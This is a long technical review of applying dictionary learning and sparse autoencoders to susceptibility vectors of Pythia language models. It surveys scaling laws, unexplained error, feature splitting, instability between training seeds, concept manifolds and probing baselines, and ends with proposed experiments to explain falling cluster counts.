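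A dictionary may therefore help even if unreliable distances caused the drop in clusters. The methods' practical performance is easiest to judge on data with known atoms. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) built such a benchmark in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where every data point is a sum of known features. One could build a similar dataset with the length, sparsity and noise of the Pythia vectors.

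### Applying the conditions to susceptibility vectors

Dictionary learning on activations starts from the hypothesis that activations are sums of feature directions. For susceptibility vectors, the sum over modes follows from the definitions. After rescaling the columns and centring the rows, the corrected vector is still a sum over modes, with each response transformed in the same way, because both steps are linear apart from a constant, which the dictionary's constant vector $b$ can absorb.

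But the definitions do not guarantee that the sum is sparse. Gordon and colleagues name three requirements: the context must match few context patterns, the token must match few token patterns, and the propensities that pair a mode's context pattern with its own token pattern must outweigh those for mixed pairs. They expect this when a token follows its context "for a clear reason". They did not measure how often that happens, and many ordinary words probably follow for several reasons at once.

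Mixed pairs also occur together by construction. If two pairs always appear in the same proportion, no method can separate them, and the best possible atom is their sum. The atoms therefore need not be the modes of the singular value decomposition. In the toy example of text after a full stop, the capital and the newline after an ambiguous context have the same propensity for the "shared, shared" pair and opposite propensities for the "shared, contrast" pair. A dictionary would find one atom for "capital after a full stop" and another for "newline after a full stop", which would be easier to interpret than the modes.

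The negative propensity in this example is a problem for an ordinary SAE. Averaging a propensity over the text and using the decomposition of $q(y\mid x)$ gives

$$\sum_{x,y}q(x)\,q(y\mid x)\,c_\alpha(x)\,u_\beta(y)=\begin{cases}s_\alpha & \text{if }\alpha=\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A mixed pair averages zero, so if it occurs at all, its propensity is positive for some tokens and negative for others. An SAE with a ReLU can't use negative weights, so it needs two atoms pointing in opposite directions to represent such a pair on its own. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats pairs of opposite atoms as an obstacle to *identifiability*, meaning that independent training runs arrive at nearly the same atoms and weights. Opposite atoms use up dictionary space, and the absolute cosine between them is close to 1, which violates the usual condition on $\mu$.

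Allowing negative weights removes the duplicates but brings back the ambiguity between 1+3 and minus atom 2. The better choice depends on how much the mixed pairs contribute. A mode's own pair has a positive average, so non-negative weights would suit vectors in which those pairs dominate.

Gordon and colleagues have only 780,000 susceptibility vectors for each model. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on 8 billion activations, about 10,000 times as many. Susceptibility vectors take far more computing to produce than activations. At the rate of the Pythia-1.4B run, producing 8 billion of them could take 140 years.

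A smaller dictionary doesn't need that many. With 5,000 atoms and five per token, each atom would occur in 780 tokens on average, though rare patterns would have far fewer examples.

With so little data, an SAE is not the obvious choice. Classical methods search for each vector's weights separately, which does not scale to modern language models, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but the data here would fit on a laptop. *DB-KSVD* also adapts the classical method K-SVD to millions of samples with thousands of dimensions. The Stanford AI Lab reports that it learns a dictionary of language model embeddings in 8 minutes, compared with an estimated 30 days for a naive version, and that its results are competitive with SAEs on all six measures of a standard benchmark.

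Bricken and colleagues' concern about overly powerful searches hardly applies to susceptibilities, because the model never takes its own susceptibility vectors as input. A researcher can therefore use the strongest search available.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes another option, BeFOND. It has no encoder and instead finds the weights through a recurrent process in which overlapping features compete to explain the input. It also adjusts the learning steps so that rare features aren't learned too slowly. On synthetic data, its lead over encoder-based methods grew as superposition increased. On language model activations, it detected single concepts better than existing SAEs while using much less training data. The Pythia vectors are likely to involve overlapping atoms, rare patterns and small samples.

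None of these methods removes sampling error from the input. The formulas above assume independent errors, but all tokens share the same draws for a given component. If the draws for one attention head happen to damage its predictions of digits, the estimates for all digits shift together, and the dictionary may learn this shift as an atom. Comparing independent chains would expose the false atom, whereas measuring more tokens with the same draws would make it look more convincing.

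As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of the proposal. Gordon and colleagues mentioned dictionary learning in one sentence but did not try it, so the case for it rests on theory and on results from related methods.

### What linear analysis of susceptibilities has found

Baker and colleagues have already broken susceptibility vectors into directions using principal component analysis, which doesn't require sparse weights. Their model has 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. They analysed the two layers separately, using 20,000 tokens from each dataset.

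The first principal component explained 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. All heads contribute to it about equally, and it separates word endings from word starts and spaces. The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it is much more informative about the model. It contrasts word endings with *induction patterns*, in which a pair of tokens repeats from earlier in the text. It also separates five heads from the other eleven, and these five are exactly the heads that earlier work had identified as the *induction circuit*, which finds the previous occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The same heads stood out in four independently trained models.

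The third component is somewhat related to closing brackets and the heads that match them, but Baker and colleagues consider it less clear than the second.

These results show that linear directions in susceptibility space can correspond to real mechanisms. They also show a limitation of principal components, which must be at right angles to each other and can't outnumber the heads. The second component puts word endings and repetitions at opposite ends of one direction, but a dictionary could give each pattern its own atom.

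Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used the same directions to change how a model develops. Let $\mu$ now stand for the list of the components' average observables, $h$ for the weights of the tokens in the training data, and $\chi$ for the matrix of susceptibilities. For small changes, and up to a constant factor,

$$d\mu=\chi\,dh,\qquad \chi=\sum_\alpha\sigma_\alpha u_\alpha v_\alpha^{\top}.$$

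Here each $u_\alpha$ is a pattern over components, and each $v_\alpha$ is a pattern over tokens. The smallest change in the data that produces a desired change in the model, when one exists, is

$$dh=\sum_{\alpha:\,\sigma_\alpha>0}\frac{1}{\sigma_\alpha}\,\langle u_\alpha,d\mu\rangle\,v_\alpha .$$

To strengthen the structure $u_2$, one therefore changes the token weights along $v_2$.

Induction patterns are the tokens with strongly negative values on the second component. Wang and Murfet multiplied the training weight of these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models at each setting. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Higher weights made them form earlier. Models with the normal weight typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

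In another experiment, Wang and Murfet trained models to recognise correctly nested brackets, using data that a model could also classify by counting opening and closing brackets. They used susceptibilities to identify strings that should make the nesting solution more complex and therefore less likely. When they added more of these strings, all 100 retrained models used counting. The opposite intervention worked less well. Average accuracy on test strings that require nesting rose from 0.31 to 0.50, but the learning coefficients did not change as predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear approximation.

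The same approach could test whether an atom describes the model's response to a real pattern. If it does, retraining the model with less weight on the tokens that use the atom should weaken the corresponding structure. Noise could spoil the test for weak atoms, because the formula divides by $\sigma_\alpha$, which amplifies errors in directions where the model responds little.

### Half the clusters match an activation feature

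Dictionaries learned from activations may already contain some of the patterns that clustering finds. Gordon and colleagues compared their 510 clusters with features from existing SAEs for Pythia-70M, because no SAEs were available for Pythia-14M. They used the SAEs for layers 2 to 4, each with 32,768 features.

The test for each cluster used up to 30 tokens, each with about 60 tokens of surrounding text. A feature counted as active on a token if its value there was at least 0.1 and at least as high as at 90% of the positions in the surrounding text. It matched the cluster if it was active on at least 80% of the sampled tokens, and 259 clusters (50.8%) had a match. Almost all matched features were active on less than 5% of the tokens in a baseline sample, which drew up to 30 tokens from each of 20 other clusters chosen at random.

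Half could be high or low, because the baseline doesn't exclude features that only detect one word, and Gordon and colleagues don't report how often features would match random occurrences of the same token. Under the matching rule, one feature can also match several clusters, as with the four clusters of the word "and", but a cluster that several narrow features cover together counts as having no match.

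Because of sampling error, a feature that is active on 75% of a cluster's tokens would still pass the 80% rule about a third of the time with 30 samples.

The comparison may also miss some features because it uses the activation at the cluster's own token, while susceptibilities concern the prediction of that token. A feature that represents "a closing quote is due" should be active one position earlier, and the comparison doesn't include that position.

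Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the figure, because a token in a single cluster may have several active features. The test shows that many susceptibility clusters correspond to something in the activations of a larger model, but it can't show whether a dictionary learned from susceptibilities would recover the other half.

### Dictionaries with millions of atoms

Until 2024, it was unclear whether dictionary learning worked on large models. That year, Anthropic and OpenAI applied SAEs to models then in commercial use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, which is fewer than one in 100,000 for the largest SAE.

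Some features were far more abstract than the punctuation and notation in the Pythia clusters. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and another to discussions of brain science. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also to images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. When the researchers changed a feature's value, the model's output changed in ways that matched the feature's interpretation.

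To decide how large each dictionary should be and how long to train it, they measured *scaling laws*. Within the range they tested, the training loss fell approximately as a power law of the computing budget when they chose the best number of features and training steps for each budget. As the budget increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. Finding rarer concepts also required larger dictionaries.

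OpenAI went further in measuring these laws. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million *latents*, their word for the entries of the code, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. The reconstruction error, as a share of the error from always predicting the mean activation, followed

$$L(C)=0.09+0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

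where $C$ is the computing power used for the SAE as a fraction of what GPT-4's own training took. Ten times as much compute reduces the second term by about 18%, and no amount reduces the first.

Gao and colleagues did not initially expect that some error would always remain. One explanation they consider is unstructured noise, which a larger dictionary reconstructs almost no better. Measuring error against dictionary size could also be useful for susceptibilities. If sampling error dominates the susceptibility vectors of a large Pythia model, the error on new vectors should stop falling at a fairly small dictionary size.

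Larger dictionaries also needed more data to converge. The number of tokens grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for GPT-4, so ten times as many latents took about 4 to 4.5 times as many tokens.

In large dictionaries, many atoms may never be used. Both groups called an atom *dead* if it was not active on any of 10 million tokens. In the Claude dictionaries, about 2% of atoms were dead at the smallest size, 35% at the middle size and 65% at the largest. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% of atoms dead without countermeasures, but two changes reduced the share to 7% in their largest SAE. At the start of training, they set the encoder's weights to match the decoder's, so that each atom responds to the direction it writes. They also added a term to the loss that trains dead atoms to reconstruct what the active ones miss. The GPT-4 dictionary had about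 15 million working atoms, compared with about 12 million in the largest Claude dictionary, which had more atoms in total.

Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. With 32 active latents per token, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. We would expect this if larger models respond to more patterns and more of those patterns act on each token. However, the result supports that explanation of the missing clusters only indirectly, because a larger model's activations also have more dimensions to reconstruct.

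## Where dictionaries fall short in large models

Sceptics of dictionary learning argue that reconstruction error never falls below a certain level, as Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, that atoms change from one training run to the next, and that dictionaries split some variables into pieces. Nearly all of this evidence comes from SAEs trained on activations, so some of the problems may come from the models themselves, some from the assumption that activations are sparse sums, and some only from how researchers train SAEs.

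### Variance that more atoms don't explain

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined a family of released SAEs for layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs differ in width but all use about 60 atoms per token. With $W$ atoms, the unexplained variance, meaning the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction misses, was close to

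$$U(W)=0.186+2.708\,W^{-0.317}.$$

This gives an error of 0.31 for 16,384 atoms and 0.22 for 1,048,576, so using 64 times as many atoms removes less than a third of the error. If the trend continued, even an infinitely large dictionary would miss 18.6% of the variance.

To find out what the error consists of, Engels and colleagues tried to predict it from the activation $x$. If $\hat x$ is the reconstruction of $x$, they looked for the matrix $B$ that brings $Bx$ as close as possible to the error $x-\hat x$. They call $Bx$ the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. A feature that the dictionary has not learned should appear in the linear error. If its direction $a$ has length 1 and is nearly at right angles to the other active features, multiplying $x$ by the matrix $aa^{\top}$ gives approximately the feature's contribution to $x$, which is missing from $\hat x$.

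The nonlinear error stayed at about 0.122 as the dictionaries grew, so the whole improvement came from the linear part. Engels and colleagues attribute the part that shrinks to *absent features*, which a larger dictionary would learn. The fitted curve then divides the error as follows:

| Atoms | Absent features | Remaining linear error | Nonlinear error | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
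| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.186 |

Larger dictionaries can add missing features, but the error that remains as they grow suggests that some of what the model computes isn't a sparse sum of the kind an SAE can find. When Engels and colleagues put the linear and nonlinear errors into the running model, each raised the next-token loss in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear error does not seem to be harmless noise. SAEs trained separately on each error reconstructed the nonlinear error less well, and the features they learned from it were harder to interpret.

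The error also varies across tokens. Large SAEs tend to reconstruct the same tokens badly as small SAEs do, so an average error of 22% can mean that an SAE reconstructs some tokens well and others poorly.

The SAE's encoder has to find the weights in a single step, but this seems to explain only a small part of the nonlinear error. When Engels and colleagues kept the atoms and used a slower search for the weights, the nonlinear error fell only slightly. Predicting part of the error from the SAE outputs of earlier layers helped more. The encoder is still limited in principle, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* recently proved. When atoms overlap, an encoder that computes each weight from one fixed projection of the input generally cannot give the exact probability that a feature is present.

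The 18.6% floor for Gemma depends on the researcher's settings, however, because the nonlinear error was lower in SAEs that use more atoms per token. The estimate also comes from extending a curve fitted to one layer well beyond the largest dictionary measured there.

### New atoms and split atoms

A larger dictionary can use its extra atoms to capture patterns that a smaller one missed, or to split patterns that the smaller one already captured. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask tried to separate these two cases using eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 atoms, for one layer of GPT-2 small. They compared each atom in a larger SAE with the most similar atom in a smaller one, and called the larger SAE's atom *novel* if the cosine similarity was at most 0.7.

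Of the 1,536 atoms in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel relative to the smallest. Bussmann and Leask inserted the larger SAE's atoms into the smaller SAE one at a time. Nearly all the novel atoms (628 of 657) lowered the reconstruction error. Most of the others (598 of 879) raised it, because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented. Inserting all the novel atoms together cut the error by almost 10%.

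An atom for the phrase "make sure", for example, had no close counterpart in the smallest SAE. Other atoms came from *feature splitting*. The smallest SAE had one atom for all weekdays, while the SAE with 49,152 atoms had separate atoms for individual days. Because larger SAEs both add new patterns and split existing ones, a dictionary's size does not show how many patterns it captures. Bussmann and Leask saw similar results in two SAEs for Pythia-410M but did not test much larger models.

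*Absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "begins with a" and "begins with ab" as two features. Whenever the second is present, so is the first, so the penalty favours a single merged atom for both. The atom for "begins with a" then stays at zero for words beginning with "ab", and a researcher who uses it to find words beginning with "a" will miss them.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that this problem disappears again in large enough dictionaries. They assume that every vector is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list, with non-negative weights. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain feature $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features beyond the $m$ most common. Their main theorem says that a good dictionary with $m$ atoms recovers every feature for which

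$$p_i\ \ge\ C\,T(m),$$

where the constant $C$ does not depend on $m$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so the list of recovered features extends to rarer ones without losing the common ones. The theorem requires the right number of atoms per input, and any two features must sometimes occur without each other. A second theorem covers parent and child features like those in the example.

The guarantee is weak. If prevalence falls with the square of a feature's rank, a dictionary needs 100 times as many atoms to guarantee 10 times as many features. Simulated dictionaries did much better. The theory is useful mainly because it makes testable predictions. Peng and colleagues tested three of them on two *embedding models*, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms.

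The first prediction is that many atoms persist at every larger size. About 70% of the atoms in the SAEs with 4,096 atoms had a match in all five larger ones, at a cosine of at least 0.7. The second is that dictionaries from different collections of text share atoms. Between 26% and 59% matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components. The third is that lost parent features come back. The table gives the share of inputs with each two-letter prefix on which the "a" atom was active, for one of the embedding models:

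| Atoms in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, merged atoms for "ab", "ap" and "as" cover most of the cases instead. But the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many atoms per input as the largest. Much of the splitting may therefore come from allowing too few atoms per input, which researchers can correct without a larger dictionary.

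These results also show an advantage of SAEs over k-means. The larger SAEs kept about as many broad features as the smaller ones and added narrow ones, whereas raising the number of k-means clusters makes every cluster smaller.

A cosine of 0.7 is a lenient standard, though. An atom that mixes two perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it can count as a match for either. When Peng and colleagues compared atoms by the inputs that activated them instead of by direction, persistence was somewhat lower, at 60% and 66% for the two models. They did not test the activations of individual tokens, so it remains open whether the features of a large chat model persist in the same way.

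### Different seeds, different atoms

SAE training starts from random weights, and in 2025 Paulo and Belrose showed that SAEs trained on the same activations can learn substantially different features when only the random seed differs. This is a serious problem if atoms are supposed to be the model's own units. A readable description of an atom doesn't show that the atom is such a unit, because atoms from SAEs trained on networks with random weights can also have plausible descriptions.

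A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that SAEs trained from different seeds will learn the same features either. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compared pairs of SAEs by matching each atom in the first to the most similar atom in the second and averaging the cosines. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the reconstruction error stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, but the agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and ended at 0.73, or 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. After the first few tens of passes, the SAEs reconstructed well but agreed no better than random ones.

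Liu found the same separation in Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. In layer 21 of Pythia-410M, SAEs of very different widths all reached agreement 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value after enough training. In 1,024 dimensions, the best chance match among a few thousand atoms has a cosine of about 0.11, so the final agreement would be around 0.5, well below the 0.7 that other studies require for a match.

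*Beyond SAEs*, a comparison from October 2026, reports better agreement between seeds, with scores of 0.78 to 0.82 for three common types of SAE on Pythia-160M at about 32 active atoms per token. The type with the best reconstruction, which explained 96% of the variance, had the lowest score, 0.51. The two studies don't contradict each other, because their layers, training times and measures differ, but both show that reconstruction is a poor guide to reproducibility.

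Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied which atoms change between training runs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 atoms each on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each atom of one SAE reappeared in the others. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few atoms were close to that average. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

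The unstable atoms seem to matter less than the stable ones. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44%, and they responded more often to word fragments. Removing unstable atoms raised the error and the model's loss much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable atoms.

As a group, the unstable atoms still occupied nearly the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't pure noise. For example, one SAE can describe a plane with a horizontal and a vertical atom, while another describes it equally well with two diagonal ones. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same behaviour in artificial data, where the SAEs recovered the right region but not the individual features in it.

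To reduce this instability, they pooled the atoms from several runs, removed duplicates and used the most stable ones to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable atoms. This makes individual atoms more trustworthy, but it requires training several SAEs instead of one.

### Variables that follow a curve

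Some of the ambiguity between runs may come from variables that have no natural division into atoms. The best-studied case is the prediction of line breaks in fixed-width text. Michaud and colleagues found that one of their 400 gradient clusters in a small Pythia model contained these line breaks. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts them in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*.

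The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, work out how much room is left, and compare this with the length of the next word. To study the count, Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. These 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Nearby counts have similar vectors.

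A dictionary with 10 million features divides the curve among ten of them. For example, one feature is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. Two or three features are active at a time, and their relative strengths give the position between them. The sum of these features follows the curve closely, with slight kinks near the feature vectors.

The curve also affects what the model does. Removing the six dimensions did substantial damage only where the next token was a line break, and replacing the count within those dimensions changed where the model broke the line. Some attention heads compare the count with the line width by rotating one curve to line up with the other. This single operation is hard to see in a list of ten features and their interactions, so Gurnee and colleagues say dictionary features carry a "complexity tax".

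The gradient cluster groups the predicted line breaks, whereas the curve describes the count at every position in a line, so together they don't show that a cluster in a small model turned into a curve as models grew. Even tiny models can learn to break lines, and they may represent the count in a similar way. But the case does show that tokens can form one clear cluster by what the model predicts, even when the model uses a continuous variable to compute that prediction.

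A circle shows how sparsity leads to such pieces. If two atoms may be active at once, four atoms at right angles reproduce every point on the circle exactly. If only one may be active, four atoms leave 18% of the variance unexplained, eight leave 5%, and 32 leave 0.3%. The fit keeps improving as atoms are added, even though the data has only one variable, the angle.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls the first solution *capture* and the second *tiling*. A *manifold* here is a smooth curve or surface on which a concept's values lie, such as a circle of weekdays. The paper proves that an ideal sparse search can capture a manifold that spans $k$ dimensions if the reconstruction error is low enough, $k$ atoms span the same dimensions, and the absolute cosine between any two atoms in the dictionary is below $1/(2k-1)$. For a curve that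 spans six dimensions, that limit is about 0.09.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For concepts such as age, temperature, colour and year, reconstructing the manifold took far more atoms than the number of dimensions it spans. The SAEs mixed the two solutions, with many partly redundant atoms covering overlapping stretches of each manifold. On the year manifold, some atoms followed the last digit, so they were active every ten years, and others followed the decade.

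Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the right unit is often a group of atoms. Atoms from one manifold don't need to point in similar directions, so the researchers grouped atoms by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This recovered the known manifolds for temperature and colour and found one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers consider the method a workaround, because atoms that take part in several concepts blur the groups. They also point out that atoms can tile a manifold in many equally good ways, which would explain some of the disagreement between seeds.

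Peng and colleagues argue instead that a curve can arise from ordinary features that tend to occur together, without any curved unit in the model. They recovered the manifolds for dates and colours from small sets of atoms. A dictionary can preserve the geometry under both interpretations, which differ on whether the atoms or the curve is more fundamental. Either way, a list of atoms is difficult to interpret because ten entries may describe one variable.

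### Probes and the question of usefulness

Even an incomplete dictionary would be worthwhile if its features did a job better than simpler tools. The usual one is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a concept in the activations. In 2025, Kantamneni and co-authors tested SAEs against such baselines on 113 yes-or-no tasks, on subjects including language, geography, public figures and biology. Luo, Feng and colleagues used the same tasks in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), and describe their result for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as consistent with the earlier one.

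In their version, each classifier may use only one number. They looked for the best single SAE feature, the best single entry of the layer's raw output and the best single neuron inside the MLP block. The scores are AUROCs:

| Source of the number | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| SAE feature | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Entry of the raw layer output | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| MLP neuron | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Unit of a diffusion model | 0.84 | 0.87 |

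On the larger model, the neurons do better than both the SAE and the raw layer output, which are within each other's margin of error. This is an awkward result for SAEs, because researchers introduced them to separate concepts that single neurons mix. However, the comparison used one existing SAE per model, so the result may reflect those SAEs as much as sparse sums in general.

The natural-gradient study tested its own method, BeFOND, on the same 113 tasks with activations from Gemma 2 2B. As the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 524,000 atoms, the accuracy of BeFOND's best single feature rose from 77.1% to 78.9%, while two common types of SAE improved by only about 0.6 percentage points. On a test of whether changing one attribute of an entity leaves its other attributes alone, BeFOND's score rose from 0.786 to 0.827, compared with 0.748 for the best ordinary SAE with the same training data.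 SAEs therefore seem to get less out of a large dictionary than they could. But the gains in detection are small, and the study mainly compares BeFOND with other dictionaries rather than with raw activations, so it doesn't settle whether dictionaries beat probes.

Another reply is that probing is the wrong test, because a probe can only find a concept that someone has already thought of and labelled. In another paper, Peng and co-authors recommend SAEs for discovering unknown concepts and advise against using them to act on known ones. The search for patterns in the Pythia models is a search for unknown concepts, so the probing results are weaker evidence against dictionaries there.

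### A model of activations without atoms or groups

The last row of the table comes from a method that assumes neither clusters nor sparse sums. Luo and colleagues trained a *diffusion model*, the kind of network behind many image generators, on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. In training, each activation $z_0$ is mixed with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,\varepsilon,\qquad 0\le t\le1.$$

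The network receives $z_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\varepsilon-z_0$, the direction from the activation to the noise. It can then generate new activations by starting from pure noise and moving in small steps in the opposite direction.

Activations generated by the diffusion model were closer to real ones than SAE reconstructions were, even though the SAE had the easier task of starting from real activations. On a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the best diffusion model for Llama 1B scored 0.53 and the SAE 1.99, while two samples of real activations scored 0.22. When Luo and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter model's activations with reconstructions, the loss rose by 0.05 with the diffusion model and by 0.20 with the SAE.

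The training loss for Llama 1B followed

$$L(C)=0.52+435.1\,C^{-0.169},$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. About 60 times as much computing halves the distance to the floor of 0.52. The scores on the 113 tasks rose along with it and had not levelled off.

This is good evidence that activations have structure that SAEs miss. It is less clear how much the method helps people interpret that structure. The largest diffusion model for Llama 1B has 3.3 billion parameters, about three times as many as Llama 1B itself. Some of its units respond to recognisable topics such as baseball, but Luo and colleagues found them with labelled examples. The model doesn't produce a list of patterns, and its units combine through many nonlinear steps instead of a simple sum.

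### What would carry over to susceptibility vectors

None of these studies used susceptibility vectors, so we can only infer the likely effect on them from the cause of each problem. Splitting and absorption come from the pressure to use few atoms when one pattern is a special case of another. Susceptibility vectors contain many such patterns, for example a closing quote and a closing quote in code, so both problems should carry over in full. If so, comparing atom counts between Pythia-14M and Pythia-1.4B would be no better than comparing cluster counts. It would be safer to count only the atoms that persist at every larger dictionary size.

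Dictionaries should also vary between training runs in larger models, but measuring this instability takes little compute. A thousand passes through 780,000 vectors amount to 780 million training examples, about a tenth of the activations that Bricken and colleagues used for their SAEs, so researchers could train dozens of dictionaries per model. However, they would need a separate baseline for chance matches in each model. With 5,000 random atoms, the best chance match has a cosine of about 0.60 in the 31 dimensions of Pythia-14M but only 0.18 in the 409 dimensions of Pythia-1.4B. A fixed threshold of 0.7 would therefore make the small model's atoms look more reproducible than they are.

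Sampling error would also set a minimum for the unexplained variance, but this minimum would be harder to interpret because some of the sampling error would look like linear error. If noise makes up half of the variance in some direction and a dictionary reproduces the rest perfectly, a matrix applied to the original vector can still predict half of what remains, because that vector includes the noise. The method of Engels and colleagues would then misclassify this predictable noise as missing structure.

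Curves are likely wherever the model's response depends on a continuous property of the context. For example, as the space left in a line shrinks, several context patterns may rise and fall in turn, and the susceptibility vectors of the line breaks would follow a curve. Short vectors make such curves hard to capture. Bhalla and colleagues' condition has the same form as the classical limit on atoms per token, so with 5,000 atoms it could cover curves that span at most three dimensions in Pythia-14M and eleven in Pythia-1.4B.

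A diffusion model is a less promising alternative here, because Luo and colleagues had about 1,300 times as many vectors. Comparing atoms with raw entries would be a stricter test for susceptibilities than for activations, because each susceptibility entry already belongs to a known component. For example, an atom that picks out closing quotes no better than the best single head would add little to the information already in the vector.

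## Which evidence would tell the explanations apart

Whether a dictionary is worth fitting to the larger models' susceptibility vectors depends on why those models produced fewer clusters. If sampling error scattered the vectors, the dictionary will partly describe that error. If irrelevant coordinates hid the groups, a better distance measure might reveal them without a dictionary. The published counts rule out the simplest versions of these explanations, but telling the others apart will take new experiments.

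### What the six counts show

Across the six Pythia models, the number of clusters has a rank correlation of −0.89 with the number of parameters and −0.88 with the number of components. These correlations are too similar to show whether the cause is tied to the number of weights or the length of the vectors. Comparing pairs of models is more useful.

The number of clusters falls from 358 in Pythia-31M to 254 in Pythia-70M. Both models have 56 components, so the number of components cannot explain the drop. The *effective* number of components still could, if they vary more independently in the larger model. Pythia-160M has 57 more clusters than Pythia-70M, even though it has nearly three times as many components and more than twice as many parameters. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same number of components and the same sampler settings, and their cluster counts differ by only eight.

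This last pair fits poorly with both the sampling explanation and the richer-model explanation, since under either one the count should fall further as the parameters more than triple. But the count may have reached a floor. Pythia-14M still produced 288 clusters when Gaussian noise replaced normal sampling, so a few hundred groups may survive almost any disturbance because their tokens and contexts are nearly identical. Repeating the Gaussian run on the larger models would show whether their counts are already at a floor.

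Chance is hard to rule out as an explanation for the differences in cluster counts. If clusters were independent rare events, a count of 250 would have a standard deviation of about 16 between runs. Allowing for variation in both counts, the gap between 358 and 254 would be about four standard deviations, and the gap between 311 and 254 a little over two. Clusters from one graph are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. Gordon and colleagues report no repeated run for any model in their January 2026 version, and the abstract of the ICML version still gives a single figure, 510.

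### Sampler settings that follow the counts

The sampler settings differ between models, and the cluster counts follow them surprisingly well. Among the four models with an inverse temperature of 3, the count falls as the number of steps between draws rises, with 510 clusters at 55 steps, 358 at 120, 311 at 140 and 254 at 200. Pythia-160M fits this pattern, although its count looks out of place when the models are sorted by size. The other two models both have an inverse temperature of 10 and 160 steps between draws, and their counts are almost the same.

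Four numbers would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, so the pattern may be a coincidence. The researchers may also have chosen longer gaps for models that were harder to sample. Longer gaps should help by making successive draws less alike, but they also give a chain more time to drift away from the trained weights.

A small first experiment would be to run Pythia-14M again with 200 steps between draws, and once more with an inverse temperature of 10. If its count fell towards 250, much of the published drop would come from the settings. If it stayed near 510, the settings would matter much less.

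### Does the number of clusters measure structure?

The search starts from random seeds, so it can find different clusters on the same graph and change the count without any change in the model.

The published procedure can also count nearly the same group twice. After finding a cluster, it removes the members from the list of possible seeds but leaves them in the graph. Suppose it finds 950 of the 1,000 tokens in a group. One of the other 50 can still be a seed, and its walk may return mostly the same 950 tokens as a new cluster. The pseudocode has no step that merges overlapping clusters.

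All six models also share the same number of neighbours, minimum cluster size and cut-off for the random walk, and these settings may suit some models better than others. For example, the walk may reach more or fewer than 10,000 tokens in a graph with different links. Varying these settings would show whether the ranking of the models depends on them.

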